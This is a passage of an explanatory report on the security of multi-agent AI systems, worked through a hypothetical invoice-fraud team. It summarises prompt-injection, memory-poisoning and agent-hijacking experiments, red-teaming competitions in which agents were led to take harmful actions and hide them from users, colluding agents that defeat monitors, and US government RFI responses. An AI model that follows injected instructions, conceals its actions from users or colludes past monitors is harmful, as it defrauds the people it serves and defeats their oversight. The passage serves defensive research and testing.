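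Waiting for human approval can also do harm. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* opens with an agent that finds a network fault at 2 a.m., checks that its repair is within policy and makes the repair. If the agent had needed approval, the fault would have lasted until someone was awake to give it.

Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that agents need human authorisation that others can verify. Verification matters because malicious software on a clerk's computer can also click "approve". The approval should come through a separate channel, as Unit 42 advises, and cover only the exact action the person saw.

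The two positions are compatible if the company chooses rare, important actions for review. Suppose the team makes 2,000 payments and changes 10 bank accounts in a month of 20 working days. Reviewing every payment would require 100 decisions a day, but reviewing every account change would require only one every two days. An employee could spend five minutes on each account change, including a phone call to the supplier, and the reviews would take less than an hour a month.

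On the approval screen, the gateway should show the employee the old account number, the new one and the outside email that the new one came from. If the coordinator writes the description instead, the employee may see "routine update, confirmed by accounts".

### Actions that nobody can undo

Rollback can reverse only some of what agents do. A company can restore an old version of the supplier file and usually cancel an order for packaging, but it may never recover a bank transfer to a criminal, and it can't take back a confidential email that a stranger has read.

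For the other actions, the company can delay when they become irreversible. The gateway could hold the first payment to any new account for two days so that a person can still cancel it. It could also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and keep deleted records for a month. These delays give a monitor or a suspicious supplier time to act, but they also make honest suppliers wait.

An uncertain result needs different treatment. Suppose the payer sends £1,840 and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the first payment went through, trying again pays the supplier twice. Binko's rule is to reconcile before repeating, so the payer's software would first check whether the bank has a payment with the same reference. The bank could also automatically detect the repeated reference and ignore the second request, but Binko notes that this detection may work only for a limited time. If the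 software still can't establish what happened, a named employee should take over.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft published a comparable design in October 2026, based on systems that customers built on its hosted-agent service. Its seven design and security practices cover ownership, identity, state, safe actions, networking, knowledge and controls, and each comes with a pre-release check. This is a vendor's account of its own product. It also generalises the customers' details, so outsiders can't easily compare it with what those customers built.

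The account is still useful because it states what the service provides and what customers have to do themselves. Microsoft runs the agents, but customers remain responsible for authorisation within their applications, data handling and the agents' effects on the business. A company could therefore buy the whole service and still suffer the invoice fraud if it never wrote a rule about new bank accounts.

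The table compares the layers with the features Microsoft described that month.

| Layer | Microsoft's hosted agents |
|---|---|
| Isolated execution | A separate sandbox for each session |
| Restricted network access | Private networking; rules on outgoing connections in preview |
| Checks on tool calls | In preview, both before a call and on its result |
| Monitoring | Traces by default for agents built with Microsoft's hosting libraries; Defender protection in preview |
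| Recovery | Versions that nobody can alter; resilient long-running jobs in preview |

Two of the most important layers, outgoing network rules and checks on tool calls, were still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production. A company that needs these layers has to build substitutes or accept the risk.

A companion post from Microsoft adds seven practices for releasing and running these systems. One is to set the service to keep users on an agent's current version before creating a new one. By default, the service sends users to the newest version, so a company that uploads a new checker for testing may put it to work on real invoices immediately. Microsoft also tells customers to rehearse recovery, and counts a rehearsal as successful only if authorised work can continue from beginning to end, which takes more than restoring the data.

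### When the checker has already failed

A layered design has to work even when an agent that should catch a bad action approves it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents built in LangGraph. The Supervisor, an ordinary program, passed each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher gathered information, the Validator decided whether to approve the task, and the Executor acted on a sandboxed database of 1,000 Enron email headers. The Researcher and the Validator ran on a Gemma 4 model. The test used 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones, each run three times.

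Before acting, the Executor could check for a signed, single-use token tied to the task. It could also check the action with a "policy oracle", a separate program that used the company's policy to determine whether the action was allowed, regardless of the Validator's output.

In the first attack, which the researchers call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval and signed it with the real secret. In the second, agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed someone had already approved the task. The Validator then judged the Researcher's summary without knowing its source.

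Safin and colleagues measured the effects of attacks on both the Executor and the Validator. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the attack skipped or overrode the Validator's genuine review. An attack can therefore bypass the Validator every time without the Executor carrying out a single unsafe task.

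| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Judgment Bypass Rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking, with Observer | On | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The 100 percent bypass rate for memory poisoning follows from the set-up, because the replaced Validator never reviewed anything. The informative result is that the Executor then carried out every unsafe task when it ran without the two checks and none when it ran with them.

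The two checks were removed one at a time, in a single run of the 60 tasks, to find out which mattered. With only the token, the system did no better than with no protection, because the attacker had the signing secret and could make valid tokens. With only the policy oracle, it did as well as with both checks. The token could still stop attackers who lack the secret, but this experiment did not test that.

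An agent whose judgement has failed can still be harmless if a separate program decides what it may do. The policy oracle did not read the poisoned document or rely on the Validator's assessment, so corrupting either one did not help an attacker.

This depends on having the right policy. In the main runs, the policy matched the answer key the researchers used to grade the tasks. They repeated the attacks with a list of permitted actions and resources written without the key, and again no unsafe task got through. But the same group wrote that list, and it agreed with the answer key on all 60 tasks. In these tasks, the type of action and the data it touched were enough to tell safe from unsafe. For the invoice team, a policy at that level of detail would have allowed the fraud, because paying a criminal and paying a supplier are the same action on the same bank account.

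The hijacking results show a different drawback. The Validator approved no unsafe tasks, but in reacting to the false approvals it also blocked about half the safe tasks. The Executor's checks couldn't prevent this because they can only refuse actions, and Safin and colleagues attribute the fall from 59.3 to 49.1 percent to variation in the Validator's judgement.

They therefore added an Observer, another call to the same model, between the Researcher and the Validator. It removed claims that someone had already approved the task and left the rest of the summary unchanged. It could not approve or block anything. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1 percent (53 of 108 attempts) to 7.4 percent (8 of 108). The Validator also began to approve unsafe tasks (3 of 72), probably because the Observer had removed text that would have led it to block them. The policy oracle stopped all three.

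An invoice company shouldn't expect its own observer to do this well. The planted claims were easy to spot, and in a separate test of 120 documents the Observer identified every one correctly. A criminal who knew about the Observer would write subtler claims.

### Rules, training or monitors?

Security engineers disagree about how much to rely on fixed rules outside the model, training the model to resist attacks, and using other models to monitor for problems.

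The case for fixed rules starts by assuming that the agent will eventually do something wrong. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, who work on Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, reached this view after running it in production for a year. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), they argue that a prompt can't guarantee that an agent will follow it, and that a control the agent can reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". A rule enforced outside the agent applies in the same way to every malicious email, however persuasive. It can also reduce the need for human approval. Mehta and Agarwal would keep approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but they point out that if people must approve every meaningful action, they are still operating the system themselves.

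Supporters of training can point out that rules can make a system less useful. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack unaided, so adding CaMeL's fixed plans reduced the number of tasks completed without measurably improving security. Training also covers situations that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, such as a summary accurate in every word but misleading as a whole.

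Its weakness is that nobody can predict which email will succeed. Wu and colleagues found that a model that resists in one setting may fail to resist when another agent passes it unfinished work.

Monitors can detect problems that are hard to express as rules, such as a payment that makes sense by itself but doesn't fit the email that led to it. The company can change a monitor's instructions in an afternoon without retraining the agents. OpenAI's retrospective test on the Hugging Face attack suggests that monitors can also raise an alarm in time.

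But a monitor reads the same deceptive text as the agent and may make the same mistakes. Safin and colleagues cite work by Ando on a related failure, in which an auditor approves an unsafe action because it matches the user's request. False alarms are another problem. If a company receives 5,000 genuine invoices and one fraudulent one, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine invoices will give staff 50 false alarms and at most one true one. Staff may soon treat these alarms like any other approval prompt.

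A rough calculation shows why companies combine all three. Suppose attackers send 10,000 malicious emails and the model follows the injected instructions in 0.5 percent of them, the lowest rate in He and Zharmagambetov's competition. Of those 50 successful injections, 10 remain if a monitor misses one in five, and one gets through if the rules stop nine of every ten. The monitor and rule figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the monitor missed every email that worked on the agent, five would get through. Adding a rule that doesn't depend on the email's content may therefore help more than adding a second model that reads it.

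For the invoice team, fixed rules should decide where money can go, because the company can describe forbidden payments in advance and can't undo them once they are made. The company should still choose a resistant model and run a monitor, since many harmful payments would break no rule, as was the case for most of the direct-harm attacks in Muruaga's tests. There is less evidence about how well these defences work between agents. Xu and colleagues found that research on protecting a single model's prompts was well established, while research on risks from interactions between agents was still largely exploratory.

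### What the architecture leaves open

Yang and colleagues propose describing every defence in five parts: the attack path it targets, what it can observe, where it can intervene, what it must trust, and what recovery remains possible. Each part exposes a gap when applied to the invoice team.

- Target path: blocking one step doesn't close every route to the same harm. An employee now confirms each new bank account by phoning the number in the supplier file. If the coordinator can still edit that number, a criminal can first send a harmless-looking change of phone number, wait a month, and then ask for the change of account. The employee will call the criminal. The rule has to protect the phone number as well as the account.
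- Observation: the gateway sees each tool call but may not see how two of them combine, so the purchasing employee could still work out the confidential price per box. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor covering the whole system may have to rely on coarse records, while one placed beside a single agent sees more detail but less of the path.
- Intervention: an alarm that arrives after the bank transfer can't prevent it. The two-day hold helps with new accounts, but a fraud that uses an existing account goes through immediately. Yang and colleagues describe one defence, SAIGuard, that tries to act much earlier by predicting how a message would change its recipient and intercepting it before delivery.
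- Trust boundary: everything depends on the gateway, its rules, the identity system, the log and the people who approve changes. An attacker who can edit the rules doesn't need to hijack an agent. The company should keep the rules where no agent can write to them and require two people to approve each change. It should also review them whenever it adds an agent or a tool, because the old rules may not cover the new connections.
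- Recovery: stopping the coordinator leaves its false records and delegated permissions in place. Yang and colleagues require a defence to state how its users will verify that the system is sound again. The invoice company could compare every account number in the supplier file with one that the supplier has confirmed outside the agents' control, and restart payments supplier by supplier as each number passes.

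## How is the security of a whole system measured?

The invoice company now has separate identities, narrow tokens, labels, a gateway and a monitor, and it wants to know whether they would stop a fraud. Attacking each agent separately and repairing the ones that fail may still leave the system vulnerable, because a model that resists an attack alone may not resist it when working in a team.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compares the security of a single agent and a team of specialist agents by giving both the same web tasks, tools and model, then attacking them with malicious web pages. In one attack, an email led to a fake Amazon login page. With GPT-5.4, the single agent gave the attacker the user's stored password in 11 percent of runs, and the team in 69 percent. One agent in the team passed on the link, another mistook the page for Amazon's and asked for the password,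 and a third supplied it. No agent checked where the email came from or whether the page belonged to Amazon.

Another of their attacks works only on teams of agents. A fake review site prompts the visiting agent for its role, and a second site contains instructions for the next agent to hand the task back to an agent with that role. The circular delegation crashed 83 percent of runs with GPT-5.2 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this weakness, because a single agent has no other agent to hand the task to.

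### Setting up the test

The company should first write down what must not happen, in terms that a program can check, such as "No money goes to an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed." A requirement like "the agents resist manipulation" is too vague. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) uses such checks in a set of simulated tasks. In the customer-support tasks, a program reads the refund log after each run and reports a failure if any refund went out without verification, whatever the agent told the customer. Some violations don't appear in a log, such as when an agent reveals a secret in conversation. Another model then has to judge the transcript, and it may judge wrongly.

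Next, the company specifies what the attacker knows and can do, because two test results are hard to compare if one attacker had ten tries and the other had a thousand. The company might assume an outsider who can send 200 emails, knows what the company buys, and can't see the agents' instructions. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing whole systems, also specifies how long the attacker's access lasts and how many agents the attacker controls.

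The tester then runs the full system with its real instructions, permissions, shared files and gateway, but with a bank account that holds no real money. The tester also has to check whether the attack reached the agents. In a third attack by Malla and Siby, which steals login tokens, GPT-5.2 agents never saw the malicious post in 21 percent of runs. The attack succeeded in 61 percent of all runs, but in 77 percent of runs where the agents saw the post.

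The tester then repeats the attacks with the connection between two agents removed and everything else unchanged. As in the four-way test described earlier, this shows whether the interaction contributed to the failure. A lower success rate does not necessarily mean that a system is more secure, because attacks can also fail when agents make mistakes. The token theft succeeded less often against GPT-5.2 teams (47 percent) than against single GPT-5.2 agents (75 percent). When Malla and Siby read the logs of failed attacks on GPT teams, they found that 22 of 26 had failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, a mistake that would also have made it fail at honest work.

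The last step is therefore to measure useful work as well as harm. The company should process one batch of genuine invoices without an attack and another during an attack.

### What to count

Four measures cover most of what the company needs to know. The results in the table are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example for the invoice team |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal | 6 of 200 fraudulent invoices lead to a payment, or 3% |
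| Blast radius | The set of actions an attacker can reach after compromising one component | With the coordinator, an attacker can edit the supplier file and request payments up to £20,000 |
| Detection delay | Time from the first harmful step to an alarm | Median of 3 hours for 4 frauds; 2 frauds never noticed |
| Task completion under attack | Share of legitimate tasks finished correctly during an attack | 170 of 200 genuine invoices, or 85%, compared with 95% normally |

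An attack success rate depends on what counts as success. ORBIT counts an attack as successful as soon as one agent carries out a harmful action. By that rule, the criminal succeeds when the coordinator changes the bank account, even if the gateway then blocks the payment, whereas a company that counts only lost money would record a failed attack. Both results are worth recording, as Safin and colleagues did by reporting a Judgment Bypass Rate alongside the unsafe actions.

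To find the blast radius, a tester can take control of each agent's output in turn and try to reach every harmful action. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) proposes stress tests that follow an injection from one agent to the others that trust it. ORBIT measures this spread as "propagation depth", the average of the agents' scores. Each agent scores 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned a harmful step without taking it, and 1 if it acted. If the reader and the coordinator act, the checker only plans and the payer refuses, the depth is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. The depth would be the same if the payer had acted and the reader had refused, although the money might then be gone. Propagation depth is useful for comparing designs, but the company also needs the list of harmful actions an attacker can reach.

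Detection delay matters because some harm can be reversed only for a limited time. The gateway holds the first payment to a new account for two days, so an alarm can save the money only if it comes within that period. Undetected frauds have no delay to include in the average, so testers have to report them separately.

An agent may also resist an attack without telling anyone, which leaves the attacker free to try again. In the fake login test, GPT-5.4 systems resisted in 57 percent of runs but warned the user in only about 1 percent.

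Completing tasks under attack is a separate requirement because some attackers only want to stop the work. Measuring it also reveals when a defence responds to every attack by refusing everything. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the same kinds of task with and without an attack, so the difference shows how much the attack lowers the score.

### A small risk, repeated

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1 percent of the time, this is about 18 percent after 20 tries and 87 percent after 200. An attacker with access to a supplier's mailbox can send 200 emails in a morning, so limiting the number of messages from each sender can reduce the risk without changing the model.

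The formula may not fit real attempts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports an average success rate across five malicious tasks of 57 percent after one try and 80 percent after 25 tries at each. If each try had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average reached only 80 percent because some attacks kept failing while others worked easily. Using an average rate in the formula can therefore overstate the risk for some tasks and understate it for others.

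An attacker who already has a working message is much more likely to succeed than one who is still searching. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took successful attacks from Gray Swan's public competition and reran them against the same models. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A low attack success rate in the competition therefore partly reflects how hard it was to find a good attack. An attacker who has found one can send it to every company that uses the same model.

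Aleksandrov and colleagues estimate the probability that a system stays safe in all of k runs. Suppose the invoice team handles a fraudulent email safely in four runs out of five. Its score for one run is 80 percent. Its score for two runs is 60 percent, because only six of the ten possible pairs contain two safe runs, and its score for five runs is zero, because one of the five was unsafe.

### Attackers who adapt

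The same CAISI tests are now mainly of historical interest, because they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time on its simulated office tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, where the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time.

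The model was the same in both tests. The 11 percent figure reflected its resistance to attacks that its developers could already have known about. Any fixed set of attacks can mislead in this way. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the details of a company's set-up.

CAISI also recommends reporting each malicious task separately, because sending a harmless email to a stranger matters less than stealing files and demanding a ransom. An average can also hide differences between models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested models against attacking models that could adapt over several turns. Across all scenarios, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8 percent of battles and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 17 percent. In a later test, Opus failed to protect a session secret in 38 of 60 battles and Gemini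 in 12. When the attacker invented an authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 battles and against Opus in none. The invoice team faced a criminal who claimed that the accounts department had confirmed a number, so the result for invented authorities is more relevant to the team than the average.

The public competition involved far more attackers. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2 percent. CAISI helped design the analysis, and the UK AI Security Institute was a partner.

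That percentage depends on two choices:

- What counts as success: in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and also hide it from the user. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24 percent of the attacks that achieved the first also achieved the second. Its success rate of 0.5 percent therefore implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. A company that loses £18,400 gains little from an agent that admits to sending it, though a prompt admission may help to recover the money.
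- What counts as an attempt: participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Dividing the successes by submissions instead of attempts gives 12.8 percent.

The results differ again when measured by the number of scenarios in which a model failed. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13, over a third, even though only a very small share of attempts against it succeeded.

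Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most effective against others. They succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from the weak Qwen3 VL model worked on Opus 4.5. A company with little time for testing should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a strong model.

Unlike most criminals, the attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they could plant only one piece of text and couldn't follow it up. The agents also worked alone, so the competition didn't test what happens after the first agent is compromised. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, and then ran a bug bounty against the software in which production agents run.

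### What 44 evaluations left out

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Most show that an attack can succeed against a team of agents, but not what the connections between the agents contributed. In 21 of the works, a single agent might also fail in the same way, so the researchers needed to test one for comparison, but only six of those 21 works included that test.

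Thirty-six works, including some already mentioned, studied failures with no single-agent equivalent, such as collusion. Studying these failures requires varying the relation between the agents, but only twelve of the works did so.

Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events. Suppose testers run the invoice team 50 times with four fraudulent emails in each run. If ten emails lead to a payment and they fall in eight different runs, the success rate is 5 percent per email and 16 percent per run. Yang and colleagues want researchers to name the unit and define the event, since two rates of 60 percent may measure different things.

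A test can also establish that an attack succeeded without establishing how. Twenty works recorded the full sequence of events, but only one of them also recorded which events depended on which. Without this information, a log might show that the reader summarised an email, the coordinator edited the supplier file and the payer sent money, but not whether the edit came from the email or from an older note. Yang and colleagues recommend mapping these dependencies and then testing them by replaying the run with one event changed or removed.

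The largest gap is how little has been measured about open systems, in which agents from other companies join, gain trust and leave. In 42 of the 44 works, the members of the team never changed. In the other two, agents could create a limited number of new agents under a single administrator.

### Benchmarks built for teams

Newer benchmarks test teams of agents directly. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) used four of these, along with two single-agent benchmarks, to evaluate a defence they developed at Oracle. MAS-Guard checks events inside each agent and messages between agents, partly with fixed rules and partly with a separate model. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Terra, including results for FIDES, the labelling system that Microsoft researchers built.

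| Benchmark | What the percentage measures | No defence | MAS-Guard | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Average score from the benchmark's attack checker | 24.0% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentLeak | Cases in which sensitive information leaks through any of four channels | 23.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| TAMAS | Cases in which the attacker achieves the objective | 7.6% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| OmniLeak | Average severity of exposure | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

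Recent models can still fail in teams, but how often depends on the test and the model. Grok-4.3, for example, scored 16.3 percent on OmniLeak without a defence. FIDES did best on two of the benchmarks, but its effect on TAMAS was well within the margin of error. Across all six benchmarks, FIDES completed too few ordinary tasks to meet the researchers' standard for usefulness, which MAS-Guard met.

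Kachuee and colleagues report an overall fall from 27.1 to 4.8 percent. More than a third of the cases come from OverThink, a single-agent benchmark in which an attack succeeds if it makes the model spend at least twice as many tokens on reasoning. The four team benchmarks alone, weighted by number of cases, show a fall from about 14 to about 5 percent. That is still a large improvement, but the benchmark attacks did not adapt to MAS-Guard, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

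A defence can also work against one kind of attacker and fail against another. ORBIT lets testers change the attack, the defence or the arrangement of agents while keeping the rest fixed. Hagag and colleagues found that a monitor that examined each action cut a compromised agent's success in coding tasks by 60 percentage points, but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded. None of the four kinds of defence they tested worked against every attack.

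In DUMA-Bench, "multi-agent" means one agent and a simulated user who can also act, not a team of agents. Across 14 models, the attack success rate rose from 26.9 percent when the agent worked without a user to 41.1 percent when the user took part. Aleksandrov and colleagues point out that the second condition adds several things at once, including a longer conversation, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them.

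Even a well-matched benchmark can't replace a test of the company's own team. An and colleagues ran one attack on teams whose agents had the same connections but different role descriptions. The attack succeeded almost every time with some descriptions and hardly ever with others. A result for another team with a coordinator and three sub-agents may therefore not apply to the invoice team.

The company can use the same check as Peters-Gill and colleagues, who divided AgentDojo's tools among teams and checked that ordinary tasks stayed about as hard as before. Without that check, a drop in successful attacks might only mean that the team had become worse at tasks in general.

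### Scoring the frameworks

Companies often choose their defences from published security frameworks, so a threat missing from a framework may also be missing from their tests. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response to a NIST request for information, scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats.

The researchers compiled an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part and explain how each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI did the initial review, and the researchers revised or removed threats that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. They grouped the final 193 into nine categories.

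Each framework got a score for every threat on a three-point scale, and the researchers set 2 as the minimum expected average. The frameworks did worst on non-determinism (agents behaving differently when given the same input), with an average of 1.231. Data leakage had the next-lowest average, 1.340.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which also produced the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, came first with 65.3 percent coverage. Yet Nguyen and colleagues write that no framework achieves majority coverage of any category. If coverage means the share of threats that a framework addresses, these statements contradict each other, because the overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the nine categories and at least one category would have to reach 65.3 percent.

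The statements are compatible if the 65.3 percent is an average score divided by the maximum score. On a scale from 1 to 3, that would be an average of 1.96, just under the expected minimum of 2, and OWASP could then score below 2 in every category. But a framework that covered none of the threats would still get 33 percent on that scale. The figure may justify ranking OWASP first, but it doesn't show that OWASP's guidance covers two-thirds of the threats.

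The choice of threats also affects the ranking, because some entries overlap heavily. For example, two entries in different groups both concern suggestions on a user's screen that run tools without showing the user, so a framework that omits this problem loses points for it twice.

The scores also describe the framework documents rather than systems secured with them. To learn which framework protects a company best, someone would have to secure copies of the same team of agents, each according to a different framework, and then attack every copy.

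## What did the US government ask, and what was it told?

Nguyen and colleagues wrote their comparison of security frameworks in response to a request for information (RFI), a formal notice in which a US agency asks the public for evidence and views. Nobody has to answer an RFI, and the agency doesn't have to follow the advice it gets.

CAISI published this RFI on 8 January 2026 and accepted comments until 9 March. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, as the government's main point of contact for companies on testing commercial AI. NIST (2026) said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

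### What CAISI wanted to know

CAISI asked about agent systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This includes an agent that pays invoices but not a chatbot that only explains them. CAISI's definition allows a system to contain several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, so a whole team of agents that handles invoices could count as one system.

The notice focuses on three classes of risk that come from the models inside these systems:

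- Hostile data: an attacker manipulates a model through the data it learns from or reads while working, for instance by poisoning its training data or planting a prompt injection.
- Backdoors: somebody has deliberately built hidden behaviour into the model.
- Harm from uncompromised models: a model that nobody has tampered with still threatens security, for instance by gaming its objective.

CAISI excluded chatbots that don't act autonomously, the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, and general information about generative AI security that isn't directly related to agents. It also excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication. This last exclusion covers much of what has gone wrong in practice. The missing access rules on Moltbook's database, for example, were an ordinary software mistake.

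Some respondents discussed such weaknesses anyway. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported non-profit that works on the security of the most advanced models, listed unsafe configuration among its four main concerns. The response from the AI company Perplexity, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that did not involve the language model's behaviour and let someone run code on a user's machine through a locally installed agent.

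The notice contains 24 questions in five groups: threats, security practices, methods of assessment, ways to limit and monitor the places where agents act, and wider matters such as research priorities. Two questions are directly about relations between agents. In 1(e), CAISI asked, "What unique security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities currently affect multi-agent systems", as distinct from single agents. In 4(c), it asked how well people manage the risks of agents' dealings with various counterparties, including "Interactions with other AI agent systems" (item v). For the invoice company, 1(e) covers what a hijacked reader could do to the coordinator, and 4(c)(v) covers what a supplier's agent could do to the team.

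CAISI named nine questions that respondents with little time should prioritise. Neither of these two questions was among the nine, nor was 2(b), which mentions multi-agent systems as one of several factors that could change how well a defence works.

CAISI may have received fewer answers because of its short list of priority questions. The Technology Policy Institute's index of filings shows at least 16 that answer 1(e), while Docusign's answers the nine priority questions and no others. But the index often lists only the group of questions a filing answers, not the individual questions, and it omits Anthropic's answer to 1(e), so it can't show how much the list affected the responses.

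### How many people answered?

The Technology Policy Institute counted "over 80 substantive" comments, while a figure of 932 also circulates. Both figures could be right, because a public docket accepts submissions of any length or quality and the institute selected those it found noteworthy. It left out several detailed filings, including those of the Future of Life Institute and the Center for a New American Security.

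The docket numbers in the index run as high as 535, so there were probably hundreds of submissions, but this doesn't confirm the figure of 932. CAISI promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time, so it may have received more than it posted.

NIST published its own summary, NIST AI 800-5, in May. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that concern about these threats holds back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters suggested that the government offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. These findings concern agents in general, and the filings give more detail about multi-agent systems.

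### What respondents feared from teams of agents

Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agent products, were concerned that one agent could use another's authority. Anthropic (2026) warned that a parent agent is likely to trust text from a compromised sub-agent more than the same text from an outside source, which gives the attacker "a promotion in perceived authority". In the invoice fraud, the criminal gained this promotion when the reader's summary made a stranger's claim look like a colleague's report.

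Li and colleagues describe a related problem, implicit delegation, in which one agent triggers another's action without a clear chain of authorisation. This can happen through a shared file as easily as through a message. A more powerful agent can then become a confused deputy, and investigators have to reconstruct the decision from several agents, files and repeated attempts.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that some companies let AI agents log in as people, which blurs authority even without an attack. Identity specialists in the foundation's working group have seen private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to examine merger documents, and insurers' AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The response doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check these reports,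 but they are among the few first-hand observations of deployed systems in these filings.

The same group asked which permissions an agent should have when it serves people whose permissions differ, a question OAuth doesn't resolve. Suppose the agent serves a chat channel of twelve people. If it may use any member's permissions, a junior employee could use it to get a file that only the director may read. If it may use only the permissions that all twelve share, it may be of little use to the director.

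Researchers at think tanks and universities gave more attention to what a group of agents might do when no single agent is clearly at fault. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a defence and foreign-policy think tank, lists five dangers: poor coordination or conflict, cascading failures, secret collusion, jailbreaks that spread between agents, and agents' inability to verify one another.

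As an example of poor coordination, they cite an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which agents shared a resource such as a fishing lake. Only two of the 15 models tested used it sustainably. For cascades, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading programs. These examples make the dangers plausible but don't show how likely such failures are in a company's own team of agents, where each agent has an assigned role and somebody can stop it.

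The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, made a similar case. Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response* that a framework certifying each agent separately could certify a dangerous system as secure. The composed failures described earlier support this argument.

Mallah's main illustration, Moltbook, is weaker. Agents there appeared to found a religion and create malware, which Mallah says nobody had designed them to do. But Wiz found that the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person using a script, so some of that behaviour may have been human. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do by themselves.

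In *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) responded for the Computing Research Association and its Computing Community Consortium, which represent computing researchers. They distinguish agents that share an objective from agents that belong to different parties with different goals. They expect more trouble when those goals conflict, because agents may adopt methods that their owners would never approve. For example, if the invoice company's agent negotiated prices with a supplier's agent, each might try to extract the other's confidential price limits.

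Several agents can also be safer than one. Anthropic pointed out that a separate agent, like the invoice team's reader, can limit the damage from a hijacking by handling untrusted content. The Frontier Model Forum mentioned opportunities for defenders but gave no details.

The respondents' requests to the government reflect these different concerns.

| Respondent | Request concerning multi-agent systems |
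|---|---|
| Anthropic | Don't prescribe security patterns between agents yet |
| Perplexity (Li and colleagues) | Develop policies for delegation and guidance on secure multi-agent design |
| OpenID Foundation | Reduce authority at each delegation and let organisations verify each other's agents |
| Center for a New American Security (Hayum and colleagues) | Support open standards for agent identity and stress-test networks of agents |
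| Future of Life Institute (Mallah) | Test whole systems and cap the number of agents that an agent may create |
| Computing Research Association (Greenstadt and colleagues) | Develop ways to detect cascading failures quickly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Develop guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely |

### Where the respondents agreed

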